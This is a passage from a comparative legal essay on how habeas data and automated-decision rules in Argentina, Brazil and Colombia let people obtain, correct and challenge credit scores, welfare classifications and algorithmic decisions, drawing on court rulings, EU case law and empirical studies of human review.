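- disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm;
- the harm would outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

The agency met only the first condition. It had not named any exception. The court said that omission was enough to decide the case but still considered the agency's arguments.

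The copyright argument failed because copyright isn't on the law's list of grounds for refusing access. The list includes commercial, industrial and professional secrets, but the court held that these are different from copyright, which a public body owned in this case. Public health is also on the list, but it justifies refusal only where another rule expressly forbids access, and no rule did.

The remaining issue was privacy. The court found that the code was separate from the users' data, and that developers should keep the two apart anyway. The agency had warned that criminals might build a fake version of the app, but they could do that without the code. The agency had also told the court that security measures could manage the risks. The judges also drew on a European Union study, which had found that 25 of 27 national contact-tracing apps were open source, and on the World Health Organization's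 recommendation to publish the code of such apps.

The agency had also promised to release the code once it was final. The court rejected this because such software keeps changing, so the code could have stayed secret indefinitely.

The judges avoided creating a general right to the state's source code. They distinguished complete transparency from "meaningful" transparency, which gives people enough information to understand and assess a system. Where publication would endanger national security or reveal trade secrets, a public body might instead provide a redacted version, an explanation or access for outside auditors. The result might therefore be different for a fraud-detection model that a ministry had bought from a private supplier, because the supplier could claim a trade secret, although the ministry would still have to prove the harm.

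Access to source code also has a technical limit. The court called source code the central element of automated decision systems. That fairly describes a program whose rules people wrote out, but much of a machine learning system's behaviour comes from numerical parameters it acquires in training. An expert given the code without the parameters could learn how the developers built the model but couldn't work out anyone's score.

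The court gave the health ministry, which had taken over the software, 15 working days to hand over the code and its full history. The ministry also had to tell Upegui whether any of its current apps used an updated version, and to secure users' data before releasing the code. The Agencia Nacional Digital, the Procuraduría and the Defensoría del Pueblo (the national ombudsman) had six months to issue guidelines on algorithmic transparency for the whole state. The body that runs Colombia's judiciary had to add the subject to its training for judges.

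Upegui won four and a half years after his request, by which time the ministry no longer offered the app. The judges noted that secrecy had also prevented people from checking whether the app handled their data accurately and securely. But they mainly enforced the right of access to public information, and habeas data was secondary.

### Joint Directive 007 and private systems

The Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo issued the guidelines on 30 September 2025 as *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025). The directive covers any system used by the state that includes AI, that assists or replaces human judgement in a decision, or that collects personal data for tracing and risk monitoring, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official sign each decision. It could apply to many systems, since T-067 cites research that counted at least 111 automated decision systems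 in testing or use in Colombian public bodies.

Each body must publish its systems' names, purposes, developers and types of data, along with a contact for objections. The requirements are stricter for systems that allocate benefits or jobs, predict fraud or crime, or profile people. For these, it must also publish:

- a general description of the variables the system considers;
- the main findings of an impact analysis carried out before launch;
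- the type and origin of any training data;
- the procedure for objecting to a decision.

This could make habeas data much more useful against a welfare agency. An applicant could read on the agency's website which variables its system considers, then use habeas data to see what the agency has recorded about her for each one, without needing the source code.

If someone asks for the code, the body decides case by case whether to release it or give a meaningful explanation in plain language. Anyone who receives the code must sign an undertaking not to use it commercially, cause harm with it or redistribute it. The ban on redistribution may hinder the public scrutiny the court wanted, since outside experts often find flaws by sharing code with each other.

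The directive also allows more secrecy than T-067 in two ways. Its harm test accepts "present or future" harm, although the court required present harm and had just rejected a hypothetical risk. It also lets bodies describe their variables in ways that protect intellectual property, although the court held that copyright doesn't justify refusing access. A directive can't override a statute, so a claimant could rely on the ruling, but an official who follows the directive might refuse her first. Cuatrecasas' *Principio de Transparencia Algorítmica en el sector público* (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives 30 March 2026 as the deadline for compliance.

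Law 1712 doesn't cover most private systems. It binds companies that perform public functions or provide public services, and only for information directly related to that work. Colombian judges have treated banking as a public service in tutela cases, so the woman could try arguing that the law covers the bank. The bank would probably claim a trade secret, and would then have to prove that disclosure would cause specific harm. She couldn't use Upegui's route against an ordinary employer or a shop, and would have to rely on Law 1581.

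### Trade secrets in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The day after T-067, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on how much a private company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the case, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the blog commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information. The CJEU had to decide what the information must contain.

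The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A detailed account of every step would not be enough, and neither would a complex formula, which she couldn't be expected to understand. It might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The claimants here and in T-067 needed different things, although the two cases look like opposites on source code. CK wanted to know why a company had judged her a poor risk, and the source code would not have told her. Upegui wanted outsiders to be able to examine a public tool that had been downloaded more than 13 million times.

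The CJEU also held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

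Brazil's LGPD is weaker on this point. The company first decides what counts as secret, and nobody independent has to check that decision unless the ANPD chooses to audit or the person sues. Argentina comes closer to the European position once a case reaches court, because confidentiality is then no excuse for withholding information from the judge. The CJEU's rulings don't bind Latin American judges but may still influence them, since the region's statutes borrow from European law and T-067 cites the GDPR as an example of meaningful transparency.

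### What kind of explanation would help the refused borrower?

According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge" the decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual technical explanations don't give people the evidence they need to challenge a decision. They distinguish people who accept a decision and want to know what to change from people who think it was wrong. Most research on explaining AI decisions serves the first group.

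Their test is the lender's own standard. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 50%. A refusal is wrong if the applicant's true chance, given the facts about her, is above 50% and the bank's model estimated it at or below that. The paper applies this test to three common methods:

- a counterfactual explanation gives a similar set of facts that would have produced a different decision;
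- LIME builds a simple approximation of the model around one person's case, and shows which facts pushed the estimate up or down;
- Anchors finds a combination of facts that almost always leads to the same result in similar cases.

Any of these might reveal something that looks absurd, for instance that asking for a larger loan improved her chances. The paper proves that such a conflict with common sense, even if common sense is right, shows only that the model is wrong about some case like hers, not necessarily about her own.

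One of their examples shows why. Each applicant has a number between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying. A faulty model doubles the number if it is below 0.5, and otherwise subtracts it from 1 and doubles the result. With an approval threshold of 0.5, the model approves people whose true chance is between roughly 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else. An applicant at 0.2 is refused, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that someone just above 0.25 would have got the loan. She objects that the bank should treat such similar people alike, and she is right. But both have at most about a one in four chance of repaying, so the bank should have refused both, and the mistake she has found is in the other person's approval.

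Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that justify overturning a decision: false information about the applicant, relevant facts the system never used, and disagreement between equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity.

Habeas data can help the refused borrower most when her file contains false information. If it lists someone else's debt, she can find the error by asking for the input data and their source, which all three countries allow for credit records. To show that the error mattered, she could use the "what-if" access that the paper proposes, running the model with corrected data to see whether the decision changes. The bank would find it hard to dismiss the result because it relies on the same model. None of the three countries' laws expressly provides for such access. A Brazilian claimant could argue that it forms part of an explanation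 of "criteria and procedures", and could cite the CJEU's remark about how different data would have changed the result.

If everything in her file is true, access alone helps her much less. The bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income were higher. That could help her with a later application, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong. She would do better to produce something the model never saw, such as a signed contract for a new job. She needs no data right to get that document, but she does need someone at the bank who is obliged to consider it, which depends on whether she has a right to have the decision reviewed.

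Predictive multiplicity arises because developers make many partly arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 equally accurate models, of which 40 would have approved her and 60 would have refused. The paper proves that a model picked at random from such a group has at least a 40% chance of misjudging her. This suggests that luck played a large part in her refusal, but the refusal was still correct if she is a poor risk. She couldn't get this evidence through habeas data, because the bank probably never trained the other models and so has no record to show her.

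The paper deliberately leaves out ethical objections to a decision, which makes explanations look less useful than they are in court. Under the STJ's 2014 ruling, companies can be liable for using sensitive or excessive information even if the score predicts repayment accurately. If a bureau admitted counting an applicant's health or political beliefs, she would have a legal claim without needing to prove that she would have repaid the loan. A list of the factors would be enough for that claim, without the weights or the code. She should therefore ask for the factors as well as the data, because the bureau may have used a fact it had no right to use, even if everything in her file is correct.

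## Does correcting or deleting a record change the decision?

Suppose the refused borrower gets her file and finds a default on a loan she never took out. All three countries let her have the entry corrected. The refusal may still stand, either because the bank never reconsiders her application or because the false entry was only part of the reason for the decision.

### What a person can ask for

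| Remedy | What the data holder does | Usual ground |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Replaces or completes the entry | It is false or incomplete |
| Updating | Adds what has happened since | It was true once, but the person has now paid the debt |
| Annotation | Keeps the entry, with a note that the person disputes it | Nobody has yet settled whether it is accurate |
| Confidentiality | Keeps the entry but stops passing it on | The holder has a reason to store it but none to share it |
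| Suppression | Deletes the entry or blocks its use | It is false, too old, discriminatory or unauthorised |

Argentina's Law 25.326 requires a data holder that learns an entry is wrong to replace or complete it without waiting for a claim, and to destroy data it no longer needs for the original purpose. The holder can refuse to delete data if deletion would harm the legitimate interests of third parties or if a law obliges it to keep the data. Banks have to keep many of their records, so asking a bank to keep data confidential may be more realistic than asking it to delete them.

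The statute does not define discriminatory data. The nearest rule is article 7, which, with a few exceptions, bans databases that "directly or indirectly" reveal racial origin, political opinions, beliefs, union membership, health or sex life. Because the ban covers indirect disclosure, an AI system that infers from pharmacy purchases that someone is ill may break the rule even though nobody recorded an illness.

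Lack of authorisation is a stronger ground in Colombia than in Argentina. Colombia's *Ley 1581 de 2012* requires prior, express and informed consent unless a law or a judge waives this requirement. Argentina also generally requires consent but exempts credit reporting, so a creditor can report a missed payment, and a bureau can pass it on, without asking the debtor.

An entry can also be misleading without stating anything false. *Acerca de los informes crediticios y su regulación argentina*, by Fernández and Barbero, describes a complaint by a man who was 26 days late with a payment to his bank. Central Bank rules did not allow anyone to class him as a defaulter for that delay. The credit bureau's report described the debt only as "overdue", without the number of days. The bureau said it had published what the bank sent, but the bank had given the number of days. In March 2020 the AAIP fined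 the bureau 90,000 pesos, close to the statutory maximum of 100,000, for keeping inaccurate data after being told to correct them.

A correction also has to reach everyone who received the wrong entry. In Argentina the data holder must notify them within five working days. This evidently did not work well for corrections ordered by a judge. In 2010 the AAIP's predecessor, citing the trouble people had in getting rulings reflected in their credit reports, set up a shared system that bureaus were supposed to check every working day. According to Fernández and Barbero, the system never went into operation, and the AAIP repealed it in 2019.

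### How long can a true debt stay on file?

Someone who did miss a payment has nothing to correct, but can ask for deletion once the entry is too old. Under article 26 of the Argentine statute, bureaus may keep data that are significant for judging a person's solvency for five years, or for two if the debtor has paid. Decree 1558 counts the five years from the "last adverse information" on file showing that the debt was due. Creditors usually report unpaid debts repeatedly, and if every report restarts the five years, the entry won't expire while the creditor keeps reporting.

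Argentine authorities took some years to reject that reading. In 2007 the data protection authority abandoned its earlier view and began counting the time from the day the debt fell due. In 2009 the national commercial appeals court held, in a case against BankBoston, that only "significant" information matters, meaning something new about how the debtor behaved, such as a new lawsuit or a judgment. It added that deleting the entry does not cancel the debt.

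The Supreme Court dealt with the question in *Catania* in 2011. Américo Catania admitted that he owed the money, but argued that the entry should have been deleted in 2003. The debt dated from 1997, and the creditor had won a judgment in 1998. Catania sued the Central Bank, which ran the database of debtors, and Citibank, which had classified him and sent in the information. The lower courts rejected his claim, but the Supreme Court reversed because the statute does not extend the five-year limit while the creditor can still sue. The Court did not have to decide whether the five years ran from the default or the judgment, because the limit had passed either way.

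Fernández and Barbero point out that other countries' laws avoid the problem by specifying when the period starts. Chile and Spain count five years from when the debt fell due. Uruguay counts from when the debt entered the database, and lets the creditor renew an unpaid entry once.

There is a serious argument for keeping old defaults on record. In 2000 the Argentine Congress voted to make credit bureaus erase every default that the debtor had already paid off. The president vetoed the clause on the ground that losing this history would make lending riskier and loans more expensive. In 2008 Congress passed a narrower amnesty for defaults between January 2000 and 10 December 2003, the years around the country's financial collapse, provided the debtor had settled or did so within 180 days. Senator Lucila Crexel made the opposing argument in a 2023 bill that would have required bureaus to delete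 a default soon after payment. She saw no point in lenders knowing about an old default by someone who has paid punctually for years.

In Colombia, judges required records to expire before Congress did. The Corte Constitucional's ruling SU-082 of 1995 treated habeas data as a right in itself, and by 2002 the court listed expiry among the principles that bind databases. C-1011 of 2008 added that a record of a short delay in payment could stay on file for no more than twice as long as the delay. Law 2157 of 2021 applies that formula to paid debts generally, with a ceiling of four years. Databases must delete the record of an unpaid debt eight years after the default.

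### What ordinary claimants get

In November 2023 a woman told the Juzgado Séptimo Administrativo de Oralidad del Circuito de Ibagué (2023) that someone had used her identity to run up debts with WOM, a phone company, and Sistecrédito, a consumer lender. She wanted both credit bureaus to delete everything they held on her within 24 hours.

WOM acknowledged that it had mishandled her request. Two days after the judge admitted the case, it cancelled the balance and had the bureaus remove the entry, so the judge declared that part of her claim moot. Sistecrédito had already answered her, and it produced promissory notes accepted with codes sent to a mobile phone and records of payments on three of the loans. When someone alleges identity theft, the lender has ten days to compare the documents behind the debt with those the person supplies. She had supplied a copy of her identity card and a screenshot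 of a criminal complaint for extortion. The codes proved only that whoever held the phone had accepted the loans, but she offered no evidence against them, so her claim against Sistecrédito failed.

The judge also refused to order the bureaus to delete anything, because obtaining authorisation is the lender's job. The bureaus and the SIC only had to answer her letters within 48 hours. The only deletion she obtained came from filing the case, before any ruling.

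Two claimants in Bucaramanga did worse. Both wanted an entry deleted because the creditor could not show that they had received the warning it must send before reporting them, and neither judgment records any claim that the debt was false. In the Juzgado Segundo Municipal de Pequeñas Causas Laborales de Bucaramanga's *Sentencia de Tutela No 037* (2024), the claimant had written to the phone company Claro in December 2023 about a default dating from January 2023. The judge dismissed the case because she had waited more than eleven months, which in his view ruled out any urgent harm. But a bad credit entry does damage each time a lender reads it, so the dismissal is hard to reconcile with a passage the judgment itself quotes, under which an old violation remains open to tutela if its effects continue.

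The other claimant had a dispute with Banco de Bogotá. In *Sentencia de Tutela No 035* (2024), issued a day earlier by the Juzgado Segundo Municipal de Pequeñas Causas Laborales de Bucaramanga, the same judge found that this claimant had also filed too late and had not proved that he made the prior request. The judge had given him one day to send proof, and he did not reply. However, his complaint quoted the bank's answer to his letter, and the bank did not reply to the judge either. A more generous judge could have taken the bank's silence as confirming his account and let the claim proceed.

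The credit bureaus in these Colombian cases also disagreed about how to count the eight-year period. TransUnion told the judge that it runs from the default. Experian said in both cases that it requires eight unbroken years of arrears, and that months of normal payment had interrupted it. Neither debt was anywhere near eight years old, so the judge did not have to decide the question.

### A worked example with invented numbers

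Take the borrower with the false default, and suppose the bank uses a simple scoring model. It adds up points to get a total, z, and turns the total into a risk of default with the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where e is about 2.718. A total of zero gives a risk of 50%, and lower totals give lower risks. All the numbers here are invented. Every applicant starts at −3. The model adds 2.2 for a recorded default and 0.9 for an address in a high-risk postcode. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%.

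| Her file | z | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False default, high-risk postcode | 0.1 | 52.5% | Refused |
| The same, with the default marked "disputed" | 0.1 | 52.5% | Refused |
| Default deleted | −2.1 | 10.9% | Refused |
| Default deleted, postcode not counted | −3.0 | 4.7% | Approved |

Deleting the false default cuts the applicant's estimated risk by about four-fifths, but she still does not get the loan. Adding a note that she disputes the entry has no effect. Such a note can make a person reading the file hesitate, but it affects a model's output only if the developer included a variable for it. Updating the record to show that a debt has been paid also has no effect if the model uses only whether a default is on record.

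Her postcode alone is enough for the bank to refuse her. A risk of 10% corresponds to a total of about −2.2, so an applicant who starts at −3 can add only 0.8 points before the bank refuses, and the postcode adds 0.9. Under this model, nobody who lives there can get a loan, however clean their record.

At a bank with a slightly different cut-off, 12%, the deletion would have been enough to get her the loan. The example therefore shows that a person can win a habeas data claim and still be refused a loan, but it doesn't show how often a correction changes the outcome.

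After the deletion, every fact in her file is true, but her neighbours' defaults still count against her in the model, and correcting her record cannot change that. The bank will say that people in that postcode default more often, and it may be right. But an estimate that is accurate on average for a neighbourhood can still be unfair to someone who has always paid.

She would need a different ground. In Argentina she could use article 26, which limits credit bureaus to financial data about solvency and credit. An address is neither, though a bureau may hold it to identify her. This argument seems good against a bureau's score but weaker against a model the bank built for itself, because the limit applies to credit information services. She could also argue that using her postcode is discriminatory, but she would have to prove that it stands in for ethnic origin. In Colombia, people must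 know the purpose of processing, so she could argue that nobody told her that her address would count against her. The bank would probably reply that its privacy notice covers any assessment of risk. In Brazil she could argue that the postcode is excessive information under Tema 710.

Even if she won her challenge to the postcode, the result might not be 4.7%. That figure assumes the bank drops the postcode term and changes nothing else. If it retrained the model without postcodes, some of the lost weight would probably shift to other facts associated with living there, such as where she shops or works.

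### Can a score be false?

The other way to challenge the result is to treat the score as personal data and ask for its correction. The legal texts give this some support. Argentina's statute defines personal data as information of any kind about an identifiable person, which covers a score. The 2008 amnesty ordered bureaus to erase debts together with their "associated ratings", so Congress evidently thought bureaus could delete a rating. *Catania* concerned a bank's classification of a debtor as well as the debt. Colombia's statute requires personal data to be truthful, exact and verifiable, and the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) start from that statute in dealing with AI systems. It would be odd to require that a system's inputs be verifiable but not its conclusions about a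 person.

The argument against correcting a score is that it is a prediction, so there is no fact for it to match. If the bank puts her risk of default at 10.9% and she repays every instalment, that does not show the estimate was wrong, since about nine in ten people with that score should repay. A judge who wanted to correct it would need a better model. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on access to financial services, finds that current data protection statutes do not typically guarantee accurate decisions, and that people may have no right to rectify a wrong inference drawn from accurate data. It compares a poor algorithm to a poor bank clerk, whose bad judgement is bad for business but not unlawful.

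Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask what is supposedly wrong with the score. The 52.5% was false in the ordinary sense, because the bank's own model gives 10.9% for her true record. Correcting that score, or one that was added up wrongly because of a programming error, doesn't require deciding whether the model is any good. If the complaint is that the model itself predicts badly, judges have no correct score to compare it with, and the sceptics seem to be right that a power to rectify records is the wrong tool.

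FIGI reports a proposal for a "right to reasonable inferences", which would go further. Before making high-risk inferences, a company would have to explain why the data are relevant and how reliable its method is. Afterwards, people could challenge inferences that can be checked, such as income, health or relationship status. For those that can't be checked, they could supply more data that might change the conclusion. FIGI notes that some will see such rules as a burden on a young industry. None of the three countries has enacted the proposal as such, but inferences that can be checked already look close to what Colombian law calls verifiable data.

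### Sisbén IV

Colombia's welfare classification is a harder test because one system's inference becomes another system's input. State bodies use the Sisbén, a survey and database run by the national planning department (DNP), to decide who gets cash transfers and other social benefits. Households answer questions about housing, health, education and income. *Habeas Data, Habemus Algorithms* (Chenou and Rodríguez Valenzuela, 2021) examines the plans for the Sisbén's fourth version and describes a score from 0 for the most vulnerable to 100 for the most prosperous. Since that version launched in 2021, households have been assigned to groups, from A for extreme poverty to D for those counted as neither poor nor vulnerable.

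The new version relies on presumed income, the system's estimate of what a household can earn. The DNP made the change because the previous version measured only living standards and did not distinguish degrees of poverty between regions. It also wanted to catch people who lied, so it arranged for the credit bureau Experian to look for inconsistencies using financial data on Sisbén users, and for Innpulsa to search the database for signs of manipulation.

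Chenou and Rodríguez Valenzuela object that presumed income, one of the system's inputs, does not exist, because nobody knows what a person will earn. They also argue that sharing data with private companies takes away the control that habeas data is meant to give, and that people have no effective way to appeal. They drew on official documents and interviews with academics and civil society. They had no access to the algorithm, so their study shows how little an applicant could find out, but not how many households the system misclassified.

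The objection to presumed income goes a little too far. Many poor Colombians work informally and have no payslips, so any agency that targets benefits by income must estimate it. The estimate is still an inference about a particular household, and it can be checked against what the household earns now. A woman who lost her job last month can seek an update on the normal ground that the figure is now wrong. Her claim is much weaker if the DNP says it is estimating what she could earn, not what she does earn. Nobody can verify that estimate, so it may fail the statute's test, but she also has no better number to replace it with.

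Survey answers are easier to correct. If the file lists a son who has moved out, or a tiled floor when hers is bare earth, she can demand a correction from the DNP as she would from any public body. The exchange with Experian adds a less obvious risk, because a loan that a thief took out in her name, like those alleged in Ibagué, could make her look better off than she told the survey. She would then have to get the loan removed from her credit file to protect her welfare claim, and might not know that the two were connected.

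Correcting an answer may still change her result too little to matter, as with the borrower at 10.9%. The Sisbén also does not grant benefits itself. Other agencies use its results to choose beneficiaries, so a household whose classification improves must still get the agency that turned it down to reconsider.

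## Can people challenge the decision itself, even when a human signed it?

Correcting a record doesn't oblige a bank or a welfare agency to reconsider its refusal. People need a rule about decisions to require that. The data protection statutes of Argentina and Brazil contain such a rule, but only for decisions based solely on automated processing. Colombia has none, so claimants there argue from the constitutional rights to due process and equality.

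| | Argentina, Law 25.326 art. 20 | Brazil, LGPD art. 20 | Colombia | EU, GDPR art. 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions? | Courts and public administration | Any controller | No express rule | Any controller |
| Which decisions? | Those that assess conduct on the sole basis of an automated profile | Solely automated ones that affect a person's interests | Whatever a judge finds arbitrary or discriminatory | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects |
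| Consequence | The act is void | The person can request a review | Depends on the judge | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Human reviewer? | The official must decide again | No express duty since 2019 | Only where due process requires one | Yes, on request, if the controller relies on contract or consent |

### Argentina's article 20

Under article 20, a court ruling or administrative act that assesses a person's conduct can't rest solely on computer processing that defines their profile or personality. An act that breaks this rule is incurably void, so an official can't validate it by signing it afterwards. The claimant has to show only that nothing else supported the act, not that the profile was wrong.

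However, the rule doesn't apply to banks, employers or other private bodies, and it covers only some automated acts of the state. If an agency refuses a benefit because a database lists the applicant as owning two cars, the system has matched a fact to an eligibility rule without assessing her conduct, and her remedy is to have the record corrected. A label such as "high risk of fraud" fits the article better, because it is a prediction about how she will behave. Even then, the agency could point to an interview or an official's memo as a further basis for the refusal.

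No prominent ruling seems to have annulled an act under this article since Congress passed it in 2000. The best-known Argentine case on an automated system challenged a whole programme, the use of facial recognition in Buenos Aires. One likely reason for the lack of rulings is that courts can already annul acts that lack adequate reasons under Argentine administrative law, and a lawyer can argue that without proving how any software worked. The short deadline for urgent claims may be another. A claimant in a hurry would bring an amparo, normally within 15 working days of the act. She may not learn that a computer profiled her until she sees her file, and waiting for it can use up much of that time.

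In 2022 Argentina approved the modernised version of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. It gives people the right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision without a chance to have their views considered, and it applies to companies too. But more countries still had to ratify the new version before it could take effect.

### Brazil's right to a review

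Article 20 of the LGPD lets people ask public and private controllers to review solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. The same article gives them the right to learn the criteria used for a decision, which is meant to help them argue their case.

Bentes, Bioni and colleagues (2023), in *Para além da proteção de dados*, compare Brazil's rule with the one it was modelled on, article 22 of the GDPR. European regulators read article 22 as a ban on solely automated decisions with serious effects, unless a contract with the person requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, put their side and contest the result. Brazil has no such ban, so the person has to object after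 the decision is made.

In other respects the Brazilian right is wider. A person need only show an effect on their "interests", which is easier than showing a legal or similarly significant effect. The right also applies whatever legal ground the controller uses for the processing, so a bank can't avoid it by relying on credit protection instead of consent. Article 21 also bars controllers from using data about a person's exercise of their rights against that person. Bentes and colleagues give the example of a credit bureau, which must not lower someone's score because they checked their own credit history.

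The LGPD sets no deadline for the review. Its general rule, that a controller must respond at once or explain why it can't, refers only to the rights listed in article 18. Bentes and colleagues think the rule should apply to reviews by analogy, at least until the ANPD regulates the subject.

### The veto of human review

The version of the LGPD that Congress passed in 2018 required the review to be done by a human. A presidential provisional measure removed that requirement in December. When Congress converted the measure into Law 13.853 of 2019, it restored the requirement in a weaker form, letting the ANPD adjust the duty to the controller's size and data volume. President Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph, and Congress did not override the veto.

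The government argued that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would hamper lenders' analysis of credit risk, making credit worse and more expensive for consumers. The argument has some merit, because a lender that makes thousands of small decisions a day can automate them cheaply, and human reviewers would add to its costs. But companies would have had to provide a review only when someone asked for one, and the paragraph already allowed lighter treatment for small firms.

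A company can now answer a request for review by running the application through software again. The second run may give a different answer if the input data have changed, which helps someone whose file contained a false default, but otherwise the same model will give the same score. Cardoso (2020) argues in *Decisões automatizadas e a (in)efetiva tutela dos direitos e garantias fundamentais* that the change also weakens the right to an explanation, since nobody has to understand the decision well enough to explain it in person.

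Bentes and colleagues report that the prevailing view among Brazilian scholars is that a human must still take part at some stage, because the LGPD read as a whole presupposes it. But Congress considered the requirement twice and the statute now lacks it, so a judge who reads it back in is undoing the veto. A claimant has a better argument that a "review" must at least be able to change the result, which running the same model again on the same data can't do. This argument applies whether a person or a machine does the reviewing.

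### What a signature does to the word "solely"

The rules in both countries stop applying once a human takes part in the decision. Bentes and colleagues give an example close to the refused borrower's case. A customer asks for a loan through online banking, and the bank's system sets the interest and grants or refuses the loan without human intervention, so article 20 applies. In a variation, an algorithm calculates the score and sends it to the account manager, who decides. The customer may then have no right to a review, even if the manager always follows the score.

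One proposal is to split decisions that combine an automated score with a manager's judgment into two parts. A bank customer could demand a review of the score if it affects her interests, and of the manager's part if the manager's contribution was not significant. European regulators take a similar line on token human involvement, and no Brazilian rule contradicts the proposal. But the customer would have trouble proving that the manager contributed little, because only the bank knows what the manager looked at.

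In December 2023 the CJEU got around this limit in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA for information and for the deletion of data she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors' weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

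The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though someone at the bank had formally refused the loan. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. Article 22 wouldn't apply to the bureau because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

No high court in Argentina, Brazil or Colombia seems to have adopted this reasoning. Brazil is the most promising place to try it, because article 20 of the LGPD expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit profile. Setting a score arguably does that, so a Brazilian judge could reach the same result as *SCHUFA* from the text alone, without asking how much weight the bank gave the score. A bureau would cite the STJ's description of scoring as a statistical method, but the court wrote that in 2014,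 before the LGPD, in deciding whether scoring was lawful.

The ruling would help much less in Argentina. Article 20 doesn't cover lenders, and it applies only when an automated profile is the "sole" basis for an act. A judge might still apply the ruling's reasoning to a welfare agency whose officials follow a risk label supplied by another ministry.

Even a complete victory on this point has a limit, because if the score counts as the decision, the bureau must review it, and the bureau doesn't lend money.

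### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Giving legal weight to a signature assumes that the person signing adds something to the decision. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as a loan officer does. But where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either.

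Laboratory tasks leave out the consequences of a real job. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking details.

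A 2020 study of a child protection hotline in the United States is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that a technical fault had made the hotline's software show staff wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

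It is less clear whether prejudice affects which advice people follow. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with civil servants, but that one took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which had probably made officials careful.

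Some offices hardly ever use their power to overrule a computer's result. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three categories with a computer-scored interview, and the category determined what help they could get. Officials could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

A low rate of overturned decisions doesn't prove that nobody was checking. Suppose a bank's system recommends 1,000 refusals and loan officers overturn six. If the system was wrong about 50 people, officers signed at least 44 wrong refusals. If it was wrong about only six, the officers may have caught every error. Someone has to examine a sample of the refusals to find out which. The borrower can't do this with habeas data because the other files aren't hers, but a regulator or a court-appointed expert could.

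The studies also suggest that a review is worth having when the reviewer has information the system didn't, as the hotline staff and the better judges did. A reviewer who can read the borrower's new job contract and change the result has the same advantage. Someone who sees only the score and the file the system used is likely to agree with the score or depart from it at random.

### A driver, a platform and an expert's report

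In 2023, Bentes and colleagues found no significant Brazilian case law on article 20. The STJ issued a significant ruling on it in June 2024 (REsp 2.135.783). The ride-hailing company 99 had removed a driver from its app for breaking its rules of conduct, and the driver sued for reinstatement and compensation.

The court ruled against the driver but held that the information 99 had used in the removal was personal data, so the LGPD applied. Drivers can therefore demand a review of an automated decision that defines their professional profile, and a platform must tell them why it removed them and let them respond. But if the alleged conduct is serious enough to endanger passengers or the platform, the platform may suspend a driver immediately and hear the defence later. If the review confirms the breach, the removal stands.

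The ruling therefore helps future drivers more than it helped this one. It applies article 20 to a decision about someone's livelihood and treats the right to respond as part of the review. But it doesn't require a human reviewer, and it lets the company review its own decision first. A driver who disagrees with the outcome still has to sue and prove that the breach didn't happen.

Brazil's labour courts have gone further on proof, although they were deciding a different question. Drivers and couriers for Uber, 99 and iFood have argued that they are employees because the apps' algorithms control their work. To prove this control, some have asked judges to appoint an expert to examine the software. Bentes and colleagues describe a split among judges. Those who refuse say documents and witnesses are enough and an inspection would expose trade secrets, even in closed proceedings. Those who agree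 say the rules governing the work are in the code, where no witness can see them.

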